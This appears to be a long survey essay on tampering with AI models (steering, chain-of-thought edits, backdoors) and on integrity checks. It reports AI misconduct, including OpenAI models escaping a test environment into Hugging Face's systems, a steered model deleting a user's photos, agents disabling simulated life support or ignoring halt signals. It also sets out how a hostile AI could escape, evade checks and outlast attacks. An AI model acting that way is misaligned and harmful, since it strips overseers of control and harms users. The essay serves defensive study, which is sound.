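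Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They gave three small open models a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked where the injection was. The injection didn't change the text, and only the first token of the answer counted, so the models couldn't find the answer by reading the text or their own output. On average, they named the right word in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. The test used concepts that the models had done well on earlier, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general.

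Much of the models' ability to report a change and name the injected word came from two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which word it named. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models more often answered that nothing had changed. Somebody with enough access to steer a model might therefore be able to use a similar method to keep it from reporting the change.

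Zou and colleagues reject the sharp distinction between sensing oddity and introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection, and neither group's evidence suggests that current models reliably detect tampering.

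### A change that models act on but don't report

Steering can strongly affect a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. The experiments tested whether models report a change in their activations along this direction, not whether they feel anything.

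Ferrara added the pain direction to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 while it did neutral tasks, then asked the model whether anything had changed and, if so, what. It named pain in none of 2,880 trials. In a separate test, the model could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction.

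A simple classifier that read the models' activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the information was available inside the models. After some extra training, the models Ferrara tried this on could report the injected state almost perfectly on new tasks. Without that training, asking while the state was still being injected made little difference. When the injection was about as strong as those earlier researchers had used to change behaviour, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

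Ferrara took the answers that Qwen models gave at the highest steering strength and showed them to unsteered copies as if somebody else had written them. The copies identified pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the version, while the steered models identified it in themselves in 1% to 4%. A system that runs many copies could therefore have them check one another's work to catch some interference that the affected copy misses, provided the attacker had not steered all of them.

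### Recovering under steering

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether models could get back on topic while being steered off it. They asked five open models to explain things such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated subject. They tuned the steering strength for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A second language model identified where an answer explicitly restarted, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

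In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights towards the topic of body positions while it explained probability. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt was mostly sensible, apart from an irrelevant reference to a law of optics, and scored 75, up from 0 for the first.

Such recoveries were rare. The measure was

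recovery rate = share of answers that restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama 3.3 restarted in 7.4% of its answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts helped. The four smaller models all had recovery rates below 1%. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track if the answer drifted, Llama 3.3 restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%, so restarts became more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

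Only the largest of the five models recovered at a notable rate. Resistance might grow with size, but the models also differed in design and training, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The measure also misses any silent recovery, and a model that never drifted far enough to need a restart would score zero.

McKenzie and colleagues ran several controls. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the restarts weren't a habit of the models. To test whether Llama 3.3 was detecting the steering, they took the off-topic openings it had written under steering and gave them to an unsteered copy to continue. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart,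 and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

Another control tested whether the model stayed on topic after a restart simply because it was continuing the sensible text it had just written. The researchers scored three kinds of answer for relevance, all written under steering. Answers with no sensible opening scored 8.7, those that continued a sensible opening borrowed from an unsteered run scored 30.4, and the text that Llama 3.3 wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. Recent sensible text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering.

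Modest evidence suggests that such a process exists. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 directions in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary that seemed connected with self-correction, and switched them off. The recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random directions left it at about 4%. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often but was no better at improving its answers, so it seems to have learned only the phrases used in self-correction.

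An attacker's simplest response to this resistance is to steer more strongly. Recoveries were most common at strengths slightly below the usual setting, and at higher strengths the answers broke down into repetition. A defender would do better to stop the steering, since the unsteered copy's attempts to recover usually succeeded.

### Whether a model detects edited reasoning

A chain of thought is easier to tamper with than activations because it is ordinary text, so the attacker doesn't need to find a steering direction or tune its strength. However, the attacker must control the text that the software feeds back to the model as its own reasoning. This attack differs from hiding puzzles on a web page to make a model think for too long.

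Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. They altered half of the chains of thought, so a model guessing whether its chain had been changed would score 50%. Some edits were drastic, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or replacing all of it with another model's.

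Without a warning that somebody might have changed their reasoning, the models did no better than guessing. With the warning, they mostly scored only a little above 50%, and often the difference could have been chance. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests they were judging whether the text looked odd rather than whether they had written it.

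Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was. In one set of exam questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They almost never located a missing or paraphrased step. An attacker who removes a useful step may therefore be harder to catch than one who adds an irrelevant step.

This experiment leaves out the leading closed models because their developers don't let outsiders edit their real chains of thought. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried the nearest substitute by writing mock reasoning into the start of the model's visible reply. They asked harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning that argued for the option it normally rejected.

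Claude Opus 4.5, an older model by now, scored 67.6% for detection when asked afterwards. This figure is the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text. Since it never wrongly disowned its own text, it must have caught about 35% of the insertions:

(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

Asking the model more probing questions raised the share it caught to as much as 95%, so the first figure understates how much it could catch with good prompts.

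Its final answer moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, often without the model identifying the text as foreign. In 25% of cases it resisted the insertion but later claimed the text as its own, and in 11% it followed the text but later disowned it. Across all the models and kinds of insertion, detection and resistance were almost unrelated. The steering experiments showed a similar gap between detecting a change and withstanding it.

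### Getting back on track

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted bad reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Some of the inserted reasoning was empty rambling, some contained errors, and some dealt with a different question. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and coding.

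The models were good at recognising irrelevant reasoning when asked to judge it, and larger models were better at this. But when the same reasoning was inserted into their own chains of thought, they mostly carried on with it. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after a short irrelevant insertion, and in 28 of them the model had continued in the style of the inserted thought. In nearly all 30, the model appeared to reconsider, but it was double-checking its work on the wrong question.

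Larger models were sometimes easier to derail. When the insertion was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The pattern appeared in three model families. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to continue in line with whatever they were given. Telling the models to look for mistakes hardly helped. A phrase prompting them to think again helped more, but after the longer misleading thoughts and the incorrect ones, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

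Models recovered much better in a later, larger experiment. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models partway through reasoning that had led them to a correct answer. They usually corrupted a single step, for example by adding a false mathematical fact, scrambling the text with random characters or replacing the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. In most settings, the models recovered almost every time. Larger models generally did better, as they had with the arithmetic errors in *Fragile Thoughts*, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones.

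The two studies' results probably differ because of how much good reasoning the model had to fall back on. Yang and colleagues put the bad thought first, so the chain contained nothing else. In the later experiment, the model had already done some correct work on the problem, at least about a tenth of the chain, before the interruption. The models mostly recovered even when the interruption was the opening of unrelated reasoning, much like those Yang and colleagues used. The later study also used only problems that all nine models could solve, which makes recovery easier.

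Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to help models recover. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. An attacker might therefore do some damage with error-free edits that would pass a fact-checking program.

Recovery also takes time. Inserting random characters, irrelevant text or false statements could make the remaining reasoning more than three times as long. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted each chain of reasoning only once. An attacker who kept control of the software could interrupt again after each recovery, until the model ran out of tokens or somebody noticed the delay.

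## Protecting a model's internals from tampering

Rewriting a model's weights, steering its activations and editing its chain of thought all require access to the computers that train or run it. Developers guard those computers mainly to keep the model secret, and those protections may not stop someone from altering it.

### Theft and tampering

Confidentiality means that nobody has copied the model without permission. Model integrity means that nobody has altered the model's data, weights or computation without permission. Either can fail without the other. A thief who copies the travel agent's weight file leaves the original unchanged, and a saboteur can overwrite part of the file without reading the rest. Published weights are not confidential, but a travel company that downloads them still needs to know that its copy is genuine.

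Security plans have concentrated on theft, partly because an operator who discovers tampering can usually reload a clean copy but cannot recall a stolen one. Politics is another reason. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that officials in Washington worry most about espionage, because Chinese hackers with Anthropic's trade secrets might match or surpass its models. Theft is also often a step towards other attacks, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

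Some precautions protect against both theft and tampering, such as limiting who can log in to the machines that hold the weights. Others help only against theft. A large model's weights may take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so a developer can slow a thief down by capping how much data leaves its network. The cap doesn't hinder a saboteur, who may need to change only one bit and doesn't have to send anything out.

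### Records of data and training

The first safeguard for a developer building the travel agent's model is a provenance record, which lists where each training document came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. If the finished model strangely favours one hotel chain, the developer can trace the reviews it learned from and remove the suspect source.

The record is useful only if the data still matches it. Some data sets are just lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. They recommend that the list's publisher supply a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data, so that anyone who downloads the data can check it. This check catches pages that changed after the publisher saw them, but it misses doctored reviews that were there from the start and rejects pages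 that their owners have innocently updated.

An insider might instead tamper with the training program, making it add poisoned examples or save altered weights. To make this harder, a developer can require a second person to approve every code change and log which code and data produced each saved copy of the model. These controls don't restrain a developer that is itself dishonest, which is the case Goldwasser and colleagues considered when they showed how a trainer could plant undetectable backdoors.

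### What a hash catches and what it misses

When training ends, the developer computes a hash of the weight file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the chance that an altered file matches the original's hash by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

The table shows a hypothetical model file that contains only one INT8 weight, before and after somebody flips the bit worth 2.

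| File contents | Weight | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| 01100001 | 97 | ca978112 |
| 01100011 | 99 | 2e7d2c03 |

The weight has barely changed, but the hash is completely different. The same would happen if somebody flipped one bit in a terabyte.

A hash isn't enough by itself, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash published beside it. The developer therefore adds a digital signature:

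s = Sign(secret key, H(file))

Here H(file) is the hash. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid s for an altered file.

This matters most for sites that distribute models to many users. In 2026, The Record reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data sets. An intruder with that access might be able to replace a popular model with an altered one. Users who checked the developer's signature would notice, even if the intruder controlled the site.

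The one-weight model also illustrates two problems that a hash doesn't detect. Suppose the weight should have been 97, but poisoned training data made it 99. The developer hashes and signs the file containing 99, so the poisoned model passes every later check. Now suppose the file correctly contains 97, but a bit flip changes the copy in memory to 99 after the computer has loaded it. The file on disk still has the right hash, so checking it again doesn't reveal the change.

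An operator could also hash the weights in memory, perhaps once an hour. This would catch lasting changes but miss any that an attacker made and reversed between two checks. Activations are harder to protect because they differ for every input, so the operator can't record correct values in advance.

### Proving that the right file is loaded

A signature is no use if the server never checks it. Hardware attestation lets somebody at another computer find out what a server has loaded. It relies on a chip with a secret key that the server's ordinary software can't read. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip combines each hash with a running value, m:

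m ← H(m, H(next component))

The weight file can be the last component. Each value of m depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value. The chip then signs m together with a random number the checker has just sent, so the server can't replay an old report. If m has the expected value, the checker can let the server take customers' requests.

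Attestation describes only what the server loaded, so it doesn't reveal later changes in memory. A program with a security hole also has the expected hash, and an attacker might exploit the hole later. The checker also has to trust the chip's maker, since anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can forge its reports.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Another check is to run the same input through a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this even though two computers often give different outputs when neither has been tampered with.

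The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times. The software always picked the most likely token, but the model still produced 80 different outputs.

In normal use, the software adds some randomness when it picks a token. A common method gives every possible token i a total score:

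zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The model supplies the score ℓᵢ, gᵢ is a random number, and the temperature T sets how much the randomness counts. The software picks the token with the highest total. Its random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and a checker who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly. The checker then calculates how far the server's token falls short of the checker's own choice:

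δ = z(checker's choice) − z(server's choice)

For example, the checker's totals might be 5.31 for "Bergen", 5.30 for "Oslo" and 1.50 for "Lisbon". If the server wrote "Oslo", δ (the gap between the highest total and the total for the word written) is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote "Lisbon", δ is 3.81, and something else has probably gone wrong. The checker caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than machines that haven't been tampered with produce.

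On honest servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then tested a server that stored its weights in 4 bits each instead of the larger format it was supposed to use. The method distinguished its output from honest output almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes were harder to detect. With one model, a slight rise in sampling temperature was difficult to tell from normal variation when the honest machines used different types of GPU.

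These tests involved wrong settings and simulated bugs, not sabotage. But the method compares only the output, so it should also detect a bit flip or a steering direction that changes a lot of what the model writes.

It won't detect poisoned training data, because the trusted copy contains the same poison, or hostile text on a web page, because both copies read it. Rare tampering may also escape. If a share q of answers has been altered, and the checker recognises every altered answer it examines, then n random checks catch at least one with probability

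1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Checking 500 answers has a 99.3% chance of catching tampering that alters one answer in 100, but only a 0.5% chance if it alters one in 100,000. A general loss of ability would therefore be easy to catch, while the bit flips that Guo and colleagues used to plant a few false facts would be much harder to detect.

Checking takes fairly little computing power because the trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token. This is often three to five times as fast, so rechecking 1% of answers would increase the total computing power needed by about 0.2% to 0.3%. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct offer a stronger guarantee but are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

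They also tested a faster check, in which the server sends a compressed record of its activations. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. However, passing the check shows only that the activations match the text, not that the model generated it. A dishonest server could supply any text it liked, run the proper model over it, and pass.

Recomputation could catch ordinary faults too. Anthropic disclosed that a bug had systematically kept its software from picking the most likely tokens, and had gone unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Hashing the weights wouldn't have revealed the bug, because it was in how the software chose tokens.

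A defence against theft can also protect a model's integrity. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses recomputation to stop a thief from smuggling out weights in a model's answers. The check leaves the thief little freedom in choosing tokens, which could stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. It also flags bugs and other anomalies. It runs on separate, isolated machines, so an intruder who controls the main server can't simply switch it off.

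### What officials ask for and what developers say

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is voluntary guidance, recommends combining the usual precautions for software from outside suppliers with provenance records for data and models. Scanning model files for known security problems helps with some risks, but the taxonomy calls for new methods to detect poisoned models. These could include searching a network's internals for signs of a backdoor and watching for triggers while the model is in use.

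It also advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm it can do. For example, the travel company could have ordinary software reject any booking above the customer's budget. This limit would work whether the model's error came from poisoned data, a bit flip or a hotel's web page.

The US government has since called for a faster move to new cryptographic standards. This affects model integrity because signatures depend on the cryptography being replaced. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

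The statement also says that both companies have "tightened security around our most capable models". It doesn't explain how, or whether the changes would detect altered weights as well as theft. The companies have good reasons to keep such details secret, but as a result outsiders have little evidence of how well either company protects its models from tampering.

### The October 2026 intrusion

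An intrusion into Anthropic's business systems provides some evidence about the company's overall security. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways in. It did so under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find.

According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents then turned to other companies' commercial software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral says they needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

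Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Chowdhary (2026) adds in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

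Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around important American technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He also said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a difficult problem for everyone.

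The Cathedral case shows that agents can get into a leading developer's business systems without defeating the software the developer wrote itself. There is no published report that Cathedral reached the weights or changed a model, so the case doesn't show that an outsider could sabotage Claude. But stolen messages might help an intruder learn who can change the weights and try to take over that person's account. The barrier between the business systems and the machines that hold the weights is therefore very important, and this incident didn't test it.

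### Whom the checks protect

Hashes, signatures, attestation and recomputation all compare a model with a version someone has approved. As long as people hold the signing keys, these checks can help keep a model under control. For example, if a model altered its own weights to escape a restriction, the new file would fail the signature check, and a properly designed server would not run it.

A hostile AI that ran its own servers would control the signing keys, so it could sign its weights and reject any file that people had altered. It could also compare its answers with those of a second copy and reload a clean version if they disagreed. It wouldn't have to invent these methods, which are public and which developers have good reasons to keep improving.

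Leaving models poorly protected so that people could sabotage one in an emergency would be dangerous, because criminals and foreign spies could use the same weakness at any time. Developers could instead use chips that run only models signed with a key that people control. This would work only as long as a hostile AI couldn't steal the key, find a flaw in the chips or get hold of other hardware. It would also give whoever held the key power over every model that ran on those chips.

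## Whether these attacks would stop a superintelligence

While a superintelligence runs on its developer's machines, people might be able to change its weights, steer its activations or choose what it reads, but anyone with that much control could usually just switch it off. Attacking its cognition would be most useful if it had escaped to machines it controlled, where attackers would have the least access.

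### Would it have a serious flaw?

The best argument that these attacks would work comes from philosophy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Because there are many kinds of goals and environments and no natural way to weight them, they reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI rises past the human level. A system could therefore be far better than any person at most tasks and still fail at some that people find easy. Schneider calls such systems "savants".

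On this view, an image classifier fooled by a slightly altered picture of a cat works differently from a human brain, so we should expect it to fail differently. People have blind spots too, such as those exposed by optical illusions, and nobody treats them as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

This makes strange errors likely even in a very capable system, but not disabling ones. Someone fooled by an optical illusion can still measure the lines with a ruler. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think an uneven system is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything, so their argument applies best to a hostile AI that falls somewhat short of superintelligence.

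The main argument that these attacks would fail is that a superintelligence could repair itself. It could attack copies of itself to find its flaws, then retrain to remove them or find ways to work around them. KataGo's failure with ring-shaped groups, for example, seems to come from miscounting liberties, which a few lines of ordinary code can count exactly. A system that knew about this weakness could run that code. It might be more reluctant to retrain, since retraining could change its goals.

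FAR.AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave subjective odds on when adversarial robustness would be solved relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy).

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The essay gives two main reasons a solution might come afterwards. Once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI, spending on robustness could rival today's spending on information security or even a country's defence budget. AI systems could also do some of the research. The essay cites cryptography as a precedent for defenders eventually winning. Codebreakers defeated the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure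 when the essay appeared. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. This makes the precedent less reassuring, because a defence that has held for decades can still fail against a better attacker.

One argument that AI systems will never become immune to these attacks is that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. A system built in 2040 would probably resist attacks from 2020 but might be vulnerable to those from 2040. High intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough protection either. Humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them, and some still lose their possessions, their freedom or their lives to cults.

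Making a system more robust may also make it less capable. In 2022, an image classifier with one of the best defences scored 84% on unaltered images, a level that undefended classifiers had reached in 2018. This loss might not protect humans for long, since a system far more capable than it needed to be could lose some ability and still be superhuman.

The 35% doesn't measure the chance that a superintelligence would have a flaw people could use to stop it, because the essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system can meet that definition even if an attacker can divert most of its resources for a while, provided the damage isn't permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of new attacks. So a superintelligence could be robust in this sense and people could still halt it temporarily. It could also fail the test only because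 attackers could redirect it towards something terrible, which wouldn't help anyone trying to stop it. The odds also predate the gains in resistance to prompt injection that developers reported in 2026.

A superintelligence seems more likely than not to have some exploitable flaw, at least for a time, because every large neural network so far has had some. It is much less certain that any flaw would be serious enough to disable the system.

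### Could people find the flaw?

Gradient descent, which changes an input step by step in the most harmful direction, is by far the most powerful method for finding adversarial inputs that no person would think of. According to the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by FAR.AI, it is basically the only way to generate adversarial examples. That slightly overstates the case, since people have written many jailbreaks by hand. Gradient descent requires the model's weights or a good substitute for them.

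People might well have the weights, because a model that escapes by copying itself leaves the original file behind unless it manages to delete it. Its developer could then practise attacks on that file for months, on isolated computers that the escaped system couldn't observe. The Go experiments suggest that finding an attack can take a small fraction of the time needed to train the target. According to the FAR.AI essay, an adversary that started from random weights was winning decisively against KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% when KataGo had a defence.

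A copy of the system's weights would be less useful to attackers if the escaped system retrained itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues' optimised text worked on only 15% of requests when they moved it from a small model to a newer one, and a superintelligence could deliberately make itself differ from the copy. Attackers with no copy would be much worse off, because they would have to experiment on the system itself, which could notice the attempts and learn from them.

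People could also have other AI systems search for attacks. Gwern's directory lists *Claudini*, a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues on automated research that discovered state-of-the-art methods of attacking language models. A helper nearly as capable as the target would make up much of the gap in ability. But the main concern in the FAR.AI essay is that a powerful system will exploit the weaker AI systems people use to keep it in check. A hostile superintelligence would be better at such attacks than the helper, and could attack it through any outputs the helper studied. It would be safer to have the helper work only on the old weight file, without contact with the live system.

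The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a far more intelligent opponent, as in a chess game where the superintelligence has only its king and pawns. A frozen copy of the superintelligence to practise on would be a similar advantage. But unlike a chess player with missing pieces, a hostile superintelligence could delay the contest until the disadvantage was gone. It could behave well until it had changed enough to make the copy useless, or until people had given it control of the machines that held the copy.

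The second condition is therefore plausible in the days or weeks after a known model suddenly escapes, but it looks much less plausible if the system has had time to prepare.

### Getting the attack to the system

A hostile system chooses what it reads and where it runs, but to trade, hire people or follow the news, it must take in text and pictures that others produced. It can't know beforehand which of them are attacks. Attackers who had found a text that stops the system could put it on millions of web pages, if they accepted that it might also stop harmless agents.

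The system could protect itself by keeping untrusted text away from its main model. If it wanted hotel prices, a small disposable model could read the web page and fill in a form, and ordinary software would accept only a number between 20 and 2,000 in the price box. A hostile sentence on the page might confuse the small model, but the software would not pass the sentence on to the main model. However, a system that took in only numbers would learn little about politics or people's intentions. It could use strict forms for routine matters and accept free text only from sources it trusted, which would leave attackers a narrow route through those sources.

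Changing the weights or activations of an escaped system is harder. Attackers would have to find out which computers it was using, break into them, and keep up if it moved. Rowhammer doesn't avoid this problem, because the attacker has to run a program on the same machine.

A backdoor planted during training has the best chance of meeting this condition, because people do most of the work before the system turns hostile. The escaped copy carries the backdoor, so people only have to get the trigger to it. A trigger can be a short phrase, which is much easier to get past a filter than pages of persuasive text. But the trigger would fail if a program paraphrased everything the model read, or if the system's own retraining had removed the backdoor.

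A reader commenting on FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* objected that its definition of "solved" blurs the line between a system that nobody can exploit and one that nobody will. The reader pointed out that an exploitable AI that takes over the world is no longer exploitable. The flaw would still exist, and somebody might even know about it, but nobody would be free to use it. An attack would have to come while people still controlled enough computers, websites and communications to deliver it.

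### Would it stop, or get worse?

Some attacks do stop current models. A single flipped bit can leave a large model unable to write a valid answer, and a planted trigger can make one produce gibberish. A superintelligence built from similar networks couldn't plan in that state. But these are the most severe disturbances, and the attacker needs access to the model's memory or must have planted the trigger during training.

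Milder disturbances are harder to predict. In the simulated lunar habitat, hostile messages led agents to switch off life support, though the agents kept all their skills. Models trained to notice activation steering became more likely to give the attacker's planted answers and less likely to collapse into nonsense. An attacker who couldn't test the attack on the real system wouldn't know which result to expect. An attack that was too weak might do nothing except reveal itself, and a somewhat stronger one might damage the system's judgement without reducing its power.

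The FAR.AI essay describes a self-driving car whose training gives it 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs, and −10 points for crashing. Somebody who puts up the stickers can make the car keep circling but can't make it crash. The essay treats this flaw as tolerable because it only delays the passenger. For people trying to stop a hostile AI, however, an endless harmless detour would be close to ideal. A flaw that keeps a system busy with something pointless can meet the fourth condition even if it leaves the system's intelligence intact.

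Stopping the model might not stop its plans. A superintelligence could have started ordinary programs, paid contractors or set machines running, and these would carry on without it. If it also ran a power grid or a chemical plant, a sudden stop could be dangerous. A successful attack on the model would give people time to deal with these other problems.

### Recovery and the arithmetic of copies

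A halted model can't restart itself, but a simple program can restart it. Once a minute, the program sends the model an easy question. If the model doesn't give a sensible answer, the program reloads the weights from a backup and clears the recent text. The program contains no neural network, so text that confuses the model doesn't affect it. A restart removes flipped bits and hostile text, but not a planted backdoor, because the backup contains it too. A model that kept encountering the backdoor's trigger would keep halting, though another copy of the model could prevent this by finding the page that contained the trigger and blocking it.

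Copies are the greatest difficulty for the attacker. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a system all read the same text, and that each one halts with a probability of 0.98, about the highest rate that any agent showed in KILLBENCH. If the copies' reactions are independent, the average number of survivors is

1,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20

and the chance that every copy halts is

0.98^1,000 ≈ 0.0000000017

or about 2 in a billion. If the copies are identical and react in exactly the same way, they all halt together or none do, and the chance of halting all of them is simply 0.98. The attack is the same in both cases, and so is its success rate on a single copy.

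Real copies would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose the 1,000 copies come in k versions, that an attack halts either every copy of a version or none of them, and that the versions react independently of one another. The chance of halting all the copies is then 0.98^k.

| Number of versions | Chance that all 1,000 copies halt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2 in a billion |

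Thirty-five versions are enough to bring the attacker's chance of success below one half. Making versions that react differently might not take much work. In KILLBENCH, telling one model's agent to ignore halt signals more than halved the share of runs that the best text stopped, with no change to the weights. But versions that look different may share a flaw. Several Go programs trained separately by different teams all lost to the same ring attack, so a hundred versions might behave more like five independent ones.

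The attacker could also try again. If the 20 survivors had escaped by luck, and each new attempt again had a 98% chance of stopping each of them, three rounds would leave an average of 0.008 survivors. The chance of having halted every copy would be

(1 − 0.02³)^1,000 ≈ 99.2%

This is the most favourable calculation for the attacker, and it assumes that the survivors go on reading what the attacker sends. If they survived because something about them made them resistant, further rounds achieve nothing. The survivors could also copy themselves between rounds. Twenty copies would become more than 1,000 after doubling six times, if they had enough computers to run on.

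Recovery might not be a serious obstacle for an attacker facing a single system with no backup. If the system is spread over many machines, the fifth condition is probably the hardest to meet. The system needs only one working copy to recover, so the attacker has to stop nearly every copy.

### What RAND considered instead

The same problem of scale affects attacks on the machines an AI runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked how the United States might respond to an AI that was spreading around the world and posed an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) described four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

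Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He examined three, and none of them was an attack on the AI's cognition. The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them:

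(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150

A windowless building with metal siding would cut the strength of the electromagnetic pulse inside it tenfold, so data centres might suffer little damage. The nuclear explosions would also wreck power grids that people needed, and other nuclear states might think a war was starting. If the AI could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled their own defences and gained very little.

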